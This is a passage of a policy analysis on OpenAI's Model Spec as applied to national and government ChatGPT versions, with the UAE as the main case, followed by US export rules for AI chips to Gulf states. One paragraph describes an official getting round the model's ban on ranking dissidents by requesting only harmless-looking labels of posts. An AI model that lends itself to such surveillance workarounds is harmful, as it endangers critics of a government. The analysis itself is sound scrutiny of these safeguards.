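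Developers can sometimes override the honesty rule too. In another example, a company tells the model to pose as "Fred" and deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4, and the model is supposed to comply. OpenAI doesn't want the model to enforce truthfulness in what developers ask for. Instead, it warns them that misleading people with the model's answers may violate its usage policies, in which case it can act against their accounts. The contract is therefore the only safeguard against a good deal of deception.

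The rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, even though OpenAI illustrates it with the Tiananmen massacre, one of the most heavily censored events in the world. OpenAI promises that localizing its consumer products will not override anything above the guideline level, so read literally, the promise does not protect this rule. In the public ChatGPT, the honesty rule probably makes up for this in part, because it treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. In a government's own version, an explicit instruction could override both rules.

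OpenAI's disclosure rule for legal omissions is stricter. The Model Spec doesn't limit it to consumer products, and a ministry can't override it because it is a system rule. Even so, a government can influence people more discreetly through an instruction than through a law. The model has to tell the user when it withholds an answer that a law forbids, but it doesn't have to mention a ministry's instruction to present events from the government's point of view, because that is ordinary customization. The model may also refuse to answer a user who asks about hidden instructions, since it is not supposed to reveal confidential ones.

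### Where the fixed rules leave room

The root rule on political persuasion is narrower than the red line on manipulation. The model should refuse to write posts that play on young Britons' economic worries to stir anti-government feeling, or a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities. It may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, whatever the cause. An information ministry could get a speech praising the government's economic record, but shouldn't get separate versions for pensioners and students.

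If the ministry requests a thousand such speeches, the model may process each request without access to the others. OpenAI says its usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. That ban would cover a ruling party's messaging before an election, but a ministry publicizing its own policies in a country without competitive elections could argue that it is neither campaigning nor lobbying.

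The Model Spec also leaves an opening for text that the user supplies. It tells the model to accept limited requests to translate, summarize or classify such text, even if the output would otherwise be restricted. For example, the model can turn a user's alumni directory into a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so transforming it adds little risk. That reasoning is sensible for a single directory but works much less well for a police force that has 50,000 posts and lacks the staff to read them.

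The red lines still apply under the exception, so the model should refuse an open request to rank dissidents. But the official's workaround, which asks only for harmless-looking labels, fits the exception well. OpenAI concedes that the model often lacks the context to recognize this kind of misuse, and says the company may block requests, monitor for unusual activity or respond to reports.

The red lines also depend on OpenAI's own conduct. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains OpenAI's public commitments about how it trains and deploys models, as well as instructions for the models. "We will not allow our models to be used" for manipulation is one of these commitments, and OpenAI can keep it by turning down a customer or by refusing to install a model where it can't see how the model is used.

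### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 as dealing largely with teenage users and mention no change to the red lines. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, less harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally the same.

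Developers and users can also still ask for a political perspective explicitly, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), but the model must not infer the preference from what it thinks a person wants to hear. An official in a monarchy should therefore get royalist answers only if someone asks for them, not because the model has guessed where the official works.

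OpenAI has changed its explanation of what root rules are for in a way that could matter in countries with restrictive laws. The blogger thezvi reports that the explanation now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law and less on preventing physical harm. thezvi considers this a mistake, though most of the key elements were in both versions. In the 2025 text, at least, the model was to follow local law only in ways consistent with OpenAI's red lines, and otherwise to add context, provide safety-critical information or refuse. Under that text, a law that required an AI service to help identify members of a banned religion should have no effect on the model.

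OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised document, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes. In March, OpenAI had said such gaps can arise because training lags behind the text or accidentally teaches something that conflicts with it, or because a model behaves differently in situations that training didn't cover. Adapting a model to a country adds another round of training and many new situations. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, which anyone with access to a national version could translate and run on it. Testing a version reserved for officials would require the government's cooperation.

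### The UAE's government version

The UAE is a harder case than Estonia. On the day OpenAI published its localization statement, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's use. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

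OpenAI officials described the intended users, but Semafor's claim about the political line rests on one unnamed person's account of what the UAE wanted. Semafor's article doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it, and the two sides were still working out the details. The Decoder repeated Semafor's claim and didn't independently confirm it. OpenAI's localization statement mentions pilots in "other countries" but doesn't name the UAE.

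The public ChatGPT in the UAE is a separate product. Albergotti reported that it would work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases OpenAI planned to follow the law and inform the user, as the consumer promises describe. He gave the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

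The government version most likely falls outside those promises. OpenAI made them for products it provides directly to consumers, and a civil servant using a tool ordered by the state is not a consumer in the ordinary sense. The Model Spec only encourages keeping the promises in ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions for organizations, and a government version is further from the public product than those subscriptions, even though OpenAI builds it and it carries the ChatGPT name.

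If so, OpenAI's rules would largely let the government version follow the monarchy's line. The operator could tell it to defend official policy, leave out opposing views and decline to discuss the royal family. The operator could not have it design propaganda for a particular ethnic group or help hunt down critics. The rules on outright falsehoods are less clear, because the model may follow an instruction to mislead while the usage policy forbids some uses of the result. OpenAI has promised never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but that promise is for first-party deployments like ChatGPT.

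The harm from this would depend on who reads the answers. Emirati officials already know their government's positions, so a chatbot that repeats them may change little. The harm matters more if the same model drafts school materials or answers citizens' questions on a ministry's website. Those citizens would be using the government's product, so the consumer promises would not cover them either.

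OpenAI says people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. In the UAE, this holds as long as the state permits the public ChatGPT, which will itself leave out what Emirati law prohibits. It is also of limited use to a pupil whose school requires a particular app. The same problem can arise in a democracy. Estonia's ITI runs on ChatGPT Edu, which looks like one of the subscriptions for organizations that OpenAI exempts, so Estonian pupils may also depend more on their own institutions than on OpenAI's promises.

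### What has become of the project

Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced the version that Semafor described, but the two have expanded the Emirati state's use of OpenAI's models. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a project to translate a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can apply. The system helps officials check permit and certificate applications against these rules. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. A pilot on food imports is in use, and the models run on infrastructure in the UAE.

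A model's political outlook hardly matters when it checks a shipment of food. The fairness rule will matter more if the system expands to permits for people. OpenAI makes it a root rule that the model shouldn't discriminate by protected traits when it helps with decisions, "unless legally or contextually required". The model may therefore treat groups differently where a regulation does. The link to the governing regulation would at least let an auditor see where the difference came from.

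The same November deals included a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education in the UAE. OpenAI's partner, Inception42, is part of G42 and will provide consulting and applied AI. If Inception42 also configures the systems, it will probably have the developer's powers, including choosing a perspective. Nothing in The National suggests that it plans to.

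Inception42 also has its own adapted model, Seraj. (It is not Jordan's school assistant Siraj.) Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, a company press release, describes it as an Arabic model for governments and businesses, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and developed jointly with Microsoft. The developers trained it further on selected Arabic data about language, culture, safety scenarios and business subjects. The release mentions cultural nuance but no political line, and there is no sign that Seraj is the version in Semafor's report. The underlying model is also not recent, since OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers.

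OpenAI made the model underlying Seraj, Microsoft helped adapt it, and a ministry gets Seraj through a platform run by Core42. OpenAI's red lines cover all deployments of its models, so taken literally they apply to Seraj too. But as with Delos in Germany, OpenAI may depend on its partners to report a breach, and they could lose business by doing so.

### Contracts and other suppliers

OpenAI's localization statement makes no exception to its red lines for any government, foreign or American. A particular government's agreement with OpenAI can still set terms that are stricter or looser than the standard usage policy. OpenAI would at least be contradicting a public commitment if it waived the ban on mass surveillance, which is one of the red lines, but it could relax a lesser rule in a private agreement without the public noticing.

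All of these limits are OpenAI's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI write their own usage policies, so a government that buys from several companies may find that one forbids what another allows. The companies also guide their models differently. According to thezvi, Anthropic's written constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. Ranked rules like OpenAI's make it easier for a ministry to work out in advance what it can override, and for an outsider to find gaps like those shown in the table above.

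### Does obeying local law make the supplier a censor?

OpenAI compares AI to electricity as national infrastructure, and argues for localization because giving people everywhere access means operating under many legal systems. It also doesn't want to decide which instructions are good for society, since it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to set a few fixed limits and allow freedom within them. If the law requires the model to omit something, the user is at least told about the omission.

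Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to censor content to operate in some countries, but he expects governments to have more trouble controlling AI than they had with social media. A language model's answers are somewhat unpredictable, and users can trick it into ignoring restrictions. Some open models are also becoming small enough to run on a phone, so people who dislike a censored chatbot could switch to one of those.

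The case against is that a chatbot company does something worse than remove other people's posts. Facebook takes down posts that someone else wrote and that may exist elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's model itself writes ChatGPT's answer about a banned subject, including whatever it leaves out or adds. The Decoder argues that small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects because generated text spreads throughout society. OpenAI may have stated the objection best in its own guideline on controversial topics, where it writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "is itself a form of agenda" and implicitly endorses the status quo.

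A notice prevents the user from mistaking a censored answer for a complete one, but it doesn't supply what is missing. It also works only if the system can detect the omission. A filter that blocks a list of topics can attach a notice to each refusal, but a model that learned in post-training to avoid a subject might give a smooth, evasive answer with no notice, as several Chinese models did in the tests described earlier.

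OpenAI's position on the public ChatGPT still seems defensible where a government bans only a narrow range of content and the notices work. If OpenAI refused to comply, the government could block the service, and users there would lose all the other answers too. Outsiders can also check whether OpenAI keeps its word by asking the same questions inside and outside the country and comparing the replies.

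OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that, in an open market, those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. This defense is much weaker for a government's own version, because an official can't easily take their work to a rival chatbot, and a citizen who needs a permit has to use the only office that issues it. OpenAI could provide much of the protection that competition would otherwise offer by extending its promises on factual balance and disclosure to any national version that answers the public, whoever operates it. It could still let a ministry's internal drafting tool argue the ministry's case.

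## What have the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtained, and on what conditions?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both want large numbers of American AI chips, and neither can import them without Washington's permission. Since July 2026, the UAE's ministries and armed forces have been able to buy the most advanced American chips without a license, a status that no other government in the Middle East has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, by contrast, has a license for a limited number. Washington's published conditions for the UAE cover who the buyers are and where the chips may end up, but not what an Emirati official may ask a model to do.

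### G42 and Microsoft

G42, whose cloud division is Core42, is behind most of the UAE's large AI projects. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. If an American supplier noticed Emirati security officials misusing a model and reported it to G42, the report would go to a company chaired by one of the country's top security officials.

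In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and work with it on cloud services and AI, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat. G42's Chinese connections had worried American officials, and in the same year G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

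Microsoft and G42 also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances, which the companies described as a binding agreement to follow best practices in developing AI securely and responsibly. The text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 promised anything about surveillance. The board seat may be more useful, because Microsoft's director can question G42's managers directly. But as a minority shareholder, Microsoft can't overrule the sheikh who controls the company.

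### From the 2025 framework to the first chips

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Under the proposed terms, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, including about 100,000 for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Most of the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the country. The UAE promised matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Dawn's *US eases export restrictions on UAE* (2026).

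Chip deliveries to the UAE have been slow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of its proposed annual share. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first batch under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the agreement was announced, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

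Many of the chips are meant for Stargate UAE, the first project of OpenAI for Countries. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced it during Trump's visit. They planned a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts operating in 2026. At the ratio of chips to power once planned for Narvik, 200 megawatts might power nearly 90,000 Nvidia chips. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

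The first phase does not appear to have opened yet. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes it as almost finished, and quotes an executive of a state AI company who said that work on the site never stopped during the war with Iran. The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, and in March attacks hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Keeping computers in the country may protect a government from foreign courts, but it also exposes them to attack by the country's enemies. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that after Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened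 ones. It is unclear how this affects the rest of Stargate UAE.

The published plans don't specify exactly who may use Stargate UAE. Besides OpenAI, American cloud companies want to use the campus to serve the region, since nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of it. G42 also hopes to rent computing power to other governments in the Middle East and Africa. The UAE could therefore become a supplier of sovereign AI as well as a customer. An African ministry that rented from G42 would have to trust both Abu Dhabi and the American companies whose chips and models G42 uses.

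### The ADNOC agreement

The Emirati state doesn't have to wait for Stargate to use OpenAI's models, because they already run on other computers in the UAE. On November 2, 2026, the state oil company ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42. It was one of four agreements that day, including the two described earlier on permits and on wider use of OpenAI's Frontier platform. Under the fourth, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, also an investor in G42, will use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess their risks.

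Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes the two uses ADNOC will start with. The first is planning whole oil fields. Engineers now study the rock, the surface equipment and the costs one after another. The new system is meant to combine these studies, using decades of data from thousands of wells, and ADNOC expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. The second is estimating what each barrel is worth while it is still underground, based on continuous forecasts of supply, demand and prices by a group of AI agents. ADNOC says its experts will keep control of consequential decisions. The company will use OpenAI's GPT models on computers inside the UAE, according to ANI's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*.

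ADNOC had already given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees, and more than 97 percent of them have taken it up. It also has its own model for studying oil reservoirs, trained on over 50 years of company data. The new agreement adds cybersecurity help through an OpenAI initiative called Daybreak Blue, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026).

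Little of this threatens anyone's rights. The agreement matters here because it gives OpenAI and Abu Dhabi more to lose if their relationship breaks down. If OpenAI ended its service, it could disrupt planning at the country's most important company, but it would also lose its largest ChatGPT Enterprise customer in the Middle East and North Africa.

OpenAI might also upset some of its investors if it cut off an Emirati agency for misuse. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund, has already backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reports that Emirati funds, including MGX, have discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's next financing round. There is no evidence that they have asked for favors in return, but OpenAI would still find it much harder to cut off an Emirati agency than to close an ordinary customer's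 account.

### Who may buy chips under the July 2026 rule?

American export controls depend on what the goods are, where they are going and who will use them. For a controlled item, the exporter usually needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. A license exception lets exporters ship certain items without applying for a license, provided they meet its conditions.

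On July 10, 2026, BIS gave the UAE much better treatment under US export rules, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It removed the country from two groups that face restrictions over chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in that group outside the international regimes through which states coordinate their export controls.

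Despite the UAE's membership of the group, BIS still requires a license to send AI chips there unless everyone who receives and uses them is on a list of approved buyers. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes this limit. The table shows the terms as of July, before Washington issued another chip rule in November. Its third column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for military goods, satellites, and other items with both civilian and military uses.

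| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips and servers without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | – |
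| Other companies | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | – |

The approval for government agencies has no quota or list of permitted uses. It doesn't extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors, so ADNOC couldn't use it to import its own chips. A company can apply to BIS to join the list of approved companies, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

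The rule does not require buyers to run American models on the chips. The interior ministry could buy servers and run an open-weight model on them, perhaps a Chinese one, without any supplier monitoring its use. Emirati agencies can now buy some of the best hardware for this without first seeking US approval. It is unclear whether any has done so.

The rule applies to those who receive and use the chips. A customer who rents computing power on G42's servers over the internet doesn't receive a chip, so the list of approved buyers probably doesn't determine whom G42 may serve. Other American rules or G42's contracts would have to do that.

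### Must G42 become American?

BIS wants G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply for new approval. It doesn't explain what becoming a US company would involve. American export lawyers told EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, that they had never seen such a condition. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake or put its most sensitive work under a separate American board.

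BIS mentions American ownership in its explanation of the rule, but not in the regulation itself. Under the regulation, both approvals expire on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so even an American-owned G42 might need BIS to act before that date.

Only the two companies would lose access to new chips on that day, although EnterpriseAM writes elsewhere that the UAE's access "runs out" then. Government agencies and the eight American companies would keep theirs. Because the approval covers new deliveries, G42 would presumably keep the chips already in its data centers, so the deadline threatens its growth more than its existing operations.

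Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the company. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

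G42 sells sovereign AI by telling governments that they can use its computers and keep the legal control they would have over their own. If G42 were American-owned, it would have to obey American court orders for those governments' data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would therefore "fatally compromise" G42's pitch. American ownership might also give people in the region some protection, since American courts and journalists could more easily find out what the company did. But it wouldn't affect the servers that Emirati agencies buy for themselves.

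### What the rule leaves in place

BIS says the new list doesn't override part 744 of the export regulations, so sales to approved buyers may still need a license because of who the buyer is or how it will use an item. Part 744 covers, for example, goods that the exporter knows will help make weapons of mass destruction, and sales to organizations on BIS's blacklists. BIS did lift some of its missile restrictions for the UAE, and Dawn notes that the changes remove limits on support for the country's drone programs.

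BIS could blacklist an Emirati agency that abused its chips, as it has done to Chinese companies that helped monitor Uyghurs. But it would have to learn about the abuse and persuade the White House to punish the government of a wartime ally. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop buyers from diverting goods to other countries, but the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for checking what an approved ministry does with its own computers.

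The rule sets no conditions on how a model behaves and does not mention human rights. BIS judges new applicants by American security and foreign policy interests and by how well they comply with export controls. When an exporter applies for a license, officials can consider whether the buyer might use the goods to violate human rights, and can refuse or attach conditions. Approved buyers skip that review. This may have made little difference for AI chips, because American officials had mostly worried that the UAE would let them reach China. But it removed one of the few points at which an official could have asked about a ministry's plans before delivery.

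### Police equipment and hacking tools

BIS also lists crime control among its reasons for controlling the goods that Strategic Trade Authorization can now cover, but the exception exempts much less police equipment from licensing than that term suggests. The scope matters because of the Gulf states' record of surveillance.

The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists items that no one may ship under this exception, including restraints, electric-shock devices, implements of torture and equipment designed for executing people. According to CustomsMobile, the execution equipment needs a license to every destination, even Canada and the United Kingdom. Encryption goods and secret listening devices are also excluded.

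A broader restriction may rule out most of what is left. An older copy of the regulations, Chan Robles' *Title 15*, bars license exceptions for specially designed crime control and detection equipment unless it is going to Australia, Japan, New Zealand or a NATO member. In July, BIS kept its general restrictions on license exceptions and did not add the UAE to the exempt countries. If the bar still has the same scope, Emirati police need a license for nearly all such equipment, just as before. BIS gives only one example of security equipment, thermal imaging cameras, which it expects American companies to use at their data centers.

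These limits apply to equipment designed for police work or spying, which AI servers are not. BIS defines a communications intercepting device as one whose design makes it primarily useful for secret listening, and says a device isn't restricted just because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping. A security agency would therefore still need a license to buy an American wiretapping device, but not to buy the servers it uses to transcribe and search the recordings.

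The change to the export rules for hacking tools may matter more. BIS opened more of the Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception (Lexaris, *15 CFR Part 740*), which covers certain tools for breaking into computers and monitoring networks. The exception has mostly been closed to government buyers in the country groups that the UAE has just left. Exporters still can't use it when they know the buyer will break into a system without its owner's permission.

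### Saudi Arabia's license

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and develop AI models. Humain and Nvidia agreed on up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The United States later approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the same number as for G42. The first 18,000 chips would use about half of that allowance.

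Humain's chatbot, Humain Chat, runs on the company's own Arabic model, ALLaM, which the Saudi data and AI authority originally developed. Humain also works with several American companies. In November 2025 it announced plans with xAI for a data center of around 500 megawatts and for the use of Grok models across Saudi Arabia.

The Saudi state would thus have its own model, ALLaM, as well as xAI's Grok. xAI could withdraw Grok, but the state would keep ALLaM because a state-owned company holds its weights. ALLaM is unlikely to match the best American models, but many tasks useful to a police force, such as sorting posts by topic, don't require the best model. Humain still needs the US government's permission to get the chips to run either one.

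A license is weaker than the UAE's standing status. It covers particular goods for a particular buyer, so Humain has to apply again when it wants more chips or a newer type. Officials can take months over an application and attach conditions. Park notes that Washington can also revoke a license for a specific product or user, and says that such a license "may be ephemeral". An approved Emirati agency, by contrast, can order and take delivery without a new American decision. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule left no more room for debate within the administration, where licenses for G42 had been contentious.

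Still, a later administration could probably, as a legal matter, remove the UAE's status as quickly as BIS granted it. BIS issued the July rule without asking for public comments, and the rule took effect four days before its official publication. But a later administration would have to change the regulations openly and offend an ally, whereas it could stop issuing Saudi licenses without announcing anything.

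Park gives two main reasons for the gap between the two countries. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status it shares only with India, while Saudi Arabia has the lower rank of Major Non-NATO Ally. American officials also have a better understanding of the Emirati system for tracking sensitive goods, and it isn't clear that Humain has anything similar. Ties to China explain less of the gap because both countries have them. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

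Timing may have played a part, though Park is cautious about this explanation. The UAE agreed on its framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed its memorandum on AI, and then waited 14 months for the July rule. If timing was a factor, a Saudi upgrade could follow. But the UAE also fought alongside the United States during that wait, and Saudi Arabia can't easily match that just by waiting.

### Why did Washington do it?

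BIS gives mainly military and economic reasons for the July rule. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In the rule, BIS adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested over $1 trillion in the United States.

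Democrats in Congress suspect that Emirati deals with a Trump family business were another reason. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had recently started. Of the first $250 million, $187 million was for Trump family entities and at least $31 million was for companies linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

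Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the World Liberty deal corruption. In June 2026, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee published a report arguing that a series of favorable American decisions followed Emirati investments (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). The report did not establish that anyone made the decisions in exchange for the investments. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and a World Liberty spokesman called the alleged link to chip policy "100% false". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives.

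In October, a shareholder of Circle, which issues a competing digital currency, sued on the company's behalf. The lawsuit alleges that the Emirati investments broke the constitutional ban on certain payments from foreign states to American officials. Circle says it did not start or authorize the suit, and no court has ruled that the World Liberty deal violated the ban.

The official reasons could explain most of the rule by themselves. Sheikh Tahnoon began lobbying for chips under President Biden, before World Liberty was an issue, and Biden's administration made the UAE a Major Defense Partner. After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House for the same kind of upgrade that India had received, and the White House was more receptive than before. But the official reasons don't rule out a private motive. The promise to MGX looks especially odd, because BIS gives it one sentence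 and no reason, and MGX is an investment fund with no obvious role in defending the Gulf.

Congress may learn more after January 2027, three months before G42's deadline, when Warren is expected to become chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which would give her greater powers to investigate. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doesn't expect even a Democratic House to reverse the cooperation completely, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other. The senators' published complaints are about money and the risk that the technology reaches China. If they lead to new conditions on the UAE's chips, those will probably concern ownership and diversion, and Emirati agencies could meet them without changing how they use AI at home.

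## How does Washington decide which states to serve?

The UAE got its new status through a rule written only for it. Since May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped a worldwide system for rationing AI chips, Washington has mostly negotiated with favored states one at a time. It has also started a program to promote American AI abroad and, in November 2026, restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. These measures show fairly clearly what American officials look for in a buyer.

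### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. The middle tier included all other countries, among them the Gulf states, Singapore, Switzerland and several NATO members. Each of these could import roughly the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security.

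A data center operator could exceed the national limit by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. Such operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. American cloud companies that took this route could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

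The rule also introduced an export control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI would have needed a license to give a middle-tier government a copy of such a model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, on the same tour that took him to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

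Switzerland and the UAE were in the same tier, so the tiers did not depend on how a government treated its citizens. But a middle-tier government knew in advance roughly what it could buy, and promising to invest in the United States did not raise the published limits.

BIS took 18 months to produce a replacement. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying another. Meanwhile, the administration made separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It announced another with Qatar on November 23, 2026, four days after the replacement took effect. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises export authorization for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centers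 that American companies operate in the country. QAI's share is twice the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule gave each middle-tier country, and the chips will probably be much more powerful than H100s.

The Commerce Department presents the deal as building on a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. It says the deal sets rigorous requirements for physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance. These conditions are meant to keep unauthorized outsiders away from the chips, but the announcement includes no limit on what the Qatari state may do with them.

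### A menu of American AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, not just chips. The department set up the American AI Exports Program, then renamed it the American SI Exports Program after a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage.

The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a buyer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invited companies to apply between April and June, divides a package into five layers: hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as education, healthcare, defense and government administration. An American company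 must lead each consortium, and the consortium must offer all five layers, although a buyer may take only some.

Under the notice, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind a model. An open-weight model may come from a foreign developer if an American-owned company adapts and supports it, but not from a developer in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The notice also bars members, subcontractors and local partners from those countries.

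In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model in a package for its own country. For example, a consortium could propose a package for France built around Mistral's models, but the US commerce secretary would have to decide that this advanced American interests.

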